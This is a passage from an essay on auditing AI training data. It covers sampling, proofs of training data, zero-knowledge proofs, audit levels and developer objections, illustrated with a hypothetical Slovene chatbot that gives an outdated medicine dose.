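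Rare material needs a different sample. If one document in 100,000 is a Slovene page about medicines, ten billion documents contain 100,000 such pages, but a random sample of 10,000 documents will probably contain none. The auditor therefore has to find the Slovene medical pages first and sample from those. If 356 of 400 sampled pages predate 2022, then about 89% of all the Slovene medical pages do, give or take three percentage points.

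The developer can label documents to make this easier. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each entry in the hash tree includes the document's source, licence and processing history. The developer can then prove that training kept to a quota, such as a maximum for each language, without revealing which documents it used. But the proof doesn't show that the labels are correct. A developer could leave the old pages unlabelled, so the auditor should run a separate language and topic classifier over the whole dataset.

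Sampling is a poor way to show that something is absent. If a developer says it removed all pirated books and the auditor finds none in 10,000 documents, the true share could still be 0.03%, which is three million documents out of ten billion.

### Cause: rewards, saved versions and repeated stages

Shen and colleagues note that developers can offset a skewed dataset in how they train the model, for example by giving some data points more weight. They conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Disclosure meant to explain a model's behaviour therefore has to cover how the developer used the data.

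The first item is a dated list of training stages, with what each one rewarded and the instructions its raters received. An auditor with access to the reward program could then give it pairs of Slovene answers that differ only in the dose. If the program scores the new dose higher, it can't have directly taught the model the old one. The auditor could do this in an afternoon, and OpenAI made much the same comparison for its goblins.

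Disclosure would also have to include a set of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Putting the same question to each checkpoint shows when a behaviour appeared. For example, if the model already often gives an outdated dose at the end of pretraining, the error can't have originated with the raters, although they may have reinforced it.

The strongest test is to go back to a checkpoint and repeat one training stage twice, once without the suspect material and once unchanged to allow for chance. Influence functions can suggest what to remove. Repeating one stage takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it can't undo anything the model learned before the checkpoint.

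### Whether the disclosed data trained this model

A dishonest developer could commit to a respectable dataset and train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that would detect this. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training run, which consists of the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor looks for signs that the transcript is false.

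One way to cheat is to search afterwards for a second dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the run's random choices from the data:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents, and *r* is a random number that the developer picks. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one comma in one document changes the whole order, which then no longer matches the saved checkpoints.

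Another way to cheat is to invent the checkpoints. Here the auditor can use a side effect of training, which is that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and then partly forgets it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text

For each interval between checkpoints, the auditor tests 1% of the documents and checks whether memorisation jumps at the right moment. Together with the check on the seed, this takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

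The same measurement limits how much of the declared data the developer can have skipped. Take the value below which 10% of held-out texts fall when ranked by their jump in memorisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 1% of texts the model did train on fall below it. If the developer secretly skipped half the declared texts, the skipped half will behave like held-out texts, and the share below the value will be

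0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

Dividing this by 10% gives 0.55, so the auditor can say that the developer skipped at most about 55% of the texts. In the experiments, this limit was usually close to the true figure.

Undeclared extra data are harder to detect because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. The auditor has to repeat parts of training and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. In one segment of a GPT-2 training run, this exposed extra text equal to 50% of the declared data, and extra computer code equal to just 5%. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition within a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

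A few thousand hidden Slovene pages would therefore almost certainly go unnoticed. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts, so it can't confirm a developer's account of the rewards. The experiments used models with up to 1 billion parameters. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which the developer publishes the roots of the dataset and starting model, and a committee checks the training by replaying parts of it.

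### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

The auditor in these schemes sees the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that running a stated procedure on a committed dataset produced a committed model.

In practice, proving every training step is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues audited had 18,000 steps. At 882 seconds per step, proving them would take about half a year, and GPT-2 is 12 times larger than the image model. Leading language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2.

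Liang and colleagues present a more limited proof, in which the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses a text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. They estimate that a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. They based these estimates on timing the main parts of the calculation separately on artificial inputs.

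Such a proof doesn't show which data trained the model, but it would give outsiders the loss, which most closed models' interfaces don't provide. A newspaper could then rank its canary by loss among 1,000 candidates and get a result with a known false positive rate. If each candidate needed its own proof, this would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor for the 13-billion-parameter model.

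The newspaper would still need to know that the model customers use is the one the provider committed to. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a model and keeps a small record of each answer, about one kilobyte per token. Auditors pose as ordinary users and later demand proof that the committed model produced the answers.

The other option is secure hardware, since some processors can keep data hidden from their own operator and sign a statement of which program they ran. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and UK AISI have used such processors to try joint evaluations in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Certifying a whole training run this way would require every processor involved to take part.

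### Objections from developers

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that their data are trade secrets. xAI is still making this argument against California's law and, according to Orr, is appealing the refusal to suspend it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) replies that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the big developers pretrain on roughly the same public text.

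That is plausible for lists of websites, though nobody can confirm it until the lists appear. It is much less convincing for filters, proportions and rewards, which can differ even between developers who use the same web pages, and which an auditor needs to know to explain a failure. Confidential access is the better reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to company takeovers, where a few people examine a rival's secrets in a "clean room" and take no part in decisions where they could misuse them.

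Even when disclosure is confidential, a developer may stay silent because it may be sued by the author of a book it admits to using. Shen and colleagues observe that the penalty for ignoring California's law is at most $2,500 per violation, so saying nothing may be cheaper than telling the truth. Larger fines would give developers more reason to disclose, as would a rule that treats an unexplained refusal as a bad sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such a rule, which financial auditors already follow.

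Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing training data than to letting auditors inspect it. A random sample of web pages will contain names, addresses and medical details, but an auditor can read it on the developer's premises and take away only counts of what it contains. A public lookup service needs limits too, because a stranger could use it to find out whether someone's deleted forum post is still in the data.

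Disclosure also creates security risks. A full list of crawled sites would show an attacker where to plant harmful text, and every auditor with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. These risks justify splitting the work between auditors and keeping the weights with the developer, but they don't justify withholding a root hash, which is useless to an attacker.

Tech Policy Press argues that if small open-source teams can afford to complete the EU template, rich companies can too. That argument holds only for the template. Naming versions, building a hash tree and opening 10,000 documents for inspection would also be cheap for a large developer. Repeating part of pretraining would be expensive, so a regulator would have to reserve it for serious failures.

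### Why the data look as they do

Orr, by contrast, complains that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why they were included. Outsiders don't know how developers' crawlers find and prioritise pages, and Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Developers also build datasets by trial and error, then describe the result as if they had planned it.

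For the Slovene chatbot, a crawler that prioritises pages with many links may collect a 2015 leaflet and miss the correction from 2022. An auditor can test whether the old pages caused the chatbot to give the old dose without knowing how the crawler chose them, but the developer needs to know this to keep the next crawl from collecting the same pages.

An auditor could check part of what Orr wants by running the developer's filter on current Slovene pages and counting how many it rejects, or by reading a random sample of the pages the developer threw away. The reasons behind a choice are harder to test. A log staff kept at the time is better evidence than a summary written two years later, and interviews can show whether the two agree.

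### Who would do the checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Its cost and readiness figures are rough estimates from January 2026, and those for the upper levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Access to training data | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's statements about training | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
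| 2 | Parts of the data, samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | All the data, with evidence such as a proof of training | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | All the data, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Level 2 would be enough to check a claim about composition if the auditor, not the company, drew the parts at random. Even at level 1, the auditor can switch filters on and off, which would settle one explanation of the wrong dose. Only levels 3 and 4 aim to detect deliberate deception, so an auditor at level 2 might miss a dataset that the company had concealed.

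Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised independent audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. They have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) does not mention training data in its description of the auditors' remit. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and the auditor assesses whether these controls work. An auditor might look at data to check, say, a filter for texts about pathogens, but nothing obliges a company to show where a wrong dose in a model's answer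 came from.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from a requirement for accredited auditors, but the objection is sound. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different depth, and a customer who saw only that both had passed would not know what either auditor had examined.

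### The wrong dose under each regime

The chatbot's wrong dose had five possible causes: old web pages, a badly translated warning, raters who used an old reference book, a dosing table in the system prompt, and the lack of a filter for Slovene. The table uses invented findings to show what an auditor could learn as disclosure increases.

| Disclosure | Finding | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
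| Today's public summary | The developer crawled the web until 2026 and used synthetic text | All five |
| Domain list, lookup service and commitment | The old leaflet and 40 copies were in the data | All five |
| Random sample of 400 Slovene medical pages | 89% predate 2022; none contains a reversed warning | Four, without the bad translation |
| System prompt, and a switch for the filters | There is no dosing table; English answers stay correct with the filters off | Old pages and raters |
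| Rater instructions and saved checkpoints | The raters did use an old book, but the old dose was common before they started | Old pages as the main cause, with some help from the raters |

The lookup service proves that the leaflet was present but doesn't narrow the list of causes. The sample removes the translation error from that list, since at most about 0.75% of the pages can contain it. The next step requires little from the developer, because the health service wrote the system prompt and a level 1 audit includes control of the filters. Probing had already made the table and the filter unlikely, but only on the assumption that they would respond to certain prompts, and the auditor can now rule them out.

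To separate the last two explanations, the auditor gives each checkpoint an answer that stops just before the number and counts how often the old dose follows:

| Version of the model | Old dose in Slovene | Old dose in English |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 71% | 9% |
| After training on example answers | 73% | 4% |
| After training on raters' rewards | 82% | 2% |

An auditor who had read only the raters' instructions would have found the old book and might have looked no further. The checkpoints show that most of the problem was there before the reward stage. To measure the raters' effect, the developer repeats that stage without their ratings of dosing answers. The rate of the old dose falls to 74%, while an unchanged rerun gives 82% again, so the ratings added about eight percentage points.

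The developer removes the old pages from the last part of pretraining, without replacing them, and repeats that part. At the end of pretraining, the model gives the old dose 38% of the time instead of 71%, so the old pages in that part account for 33 points. The remaining 38 points may come from old pages the model trained on earlier, whose effect is already in the checkpoint. Only training from scratch without any of the old pages would show how much of the 38 points they explain. To see the effect on what patients read, the developer would also have to repeat post-training.

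Suppose the developer then gives the raters a current book and repeats the reward stage, and the model now gives the old dose only 3% of the time. Patients would be safe, but this wouldn't show that the old book was the main cause of the error. The model still gave the old dose 74% of the time in the rerun without the dosing ratings, so the error came mostly from the web pages, and the new ratings corrected it.
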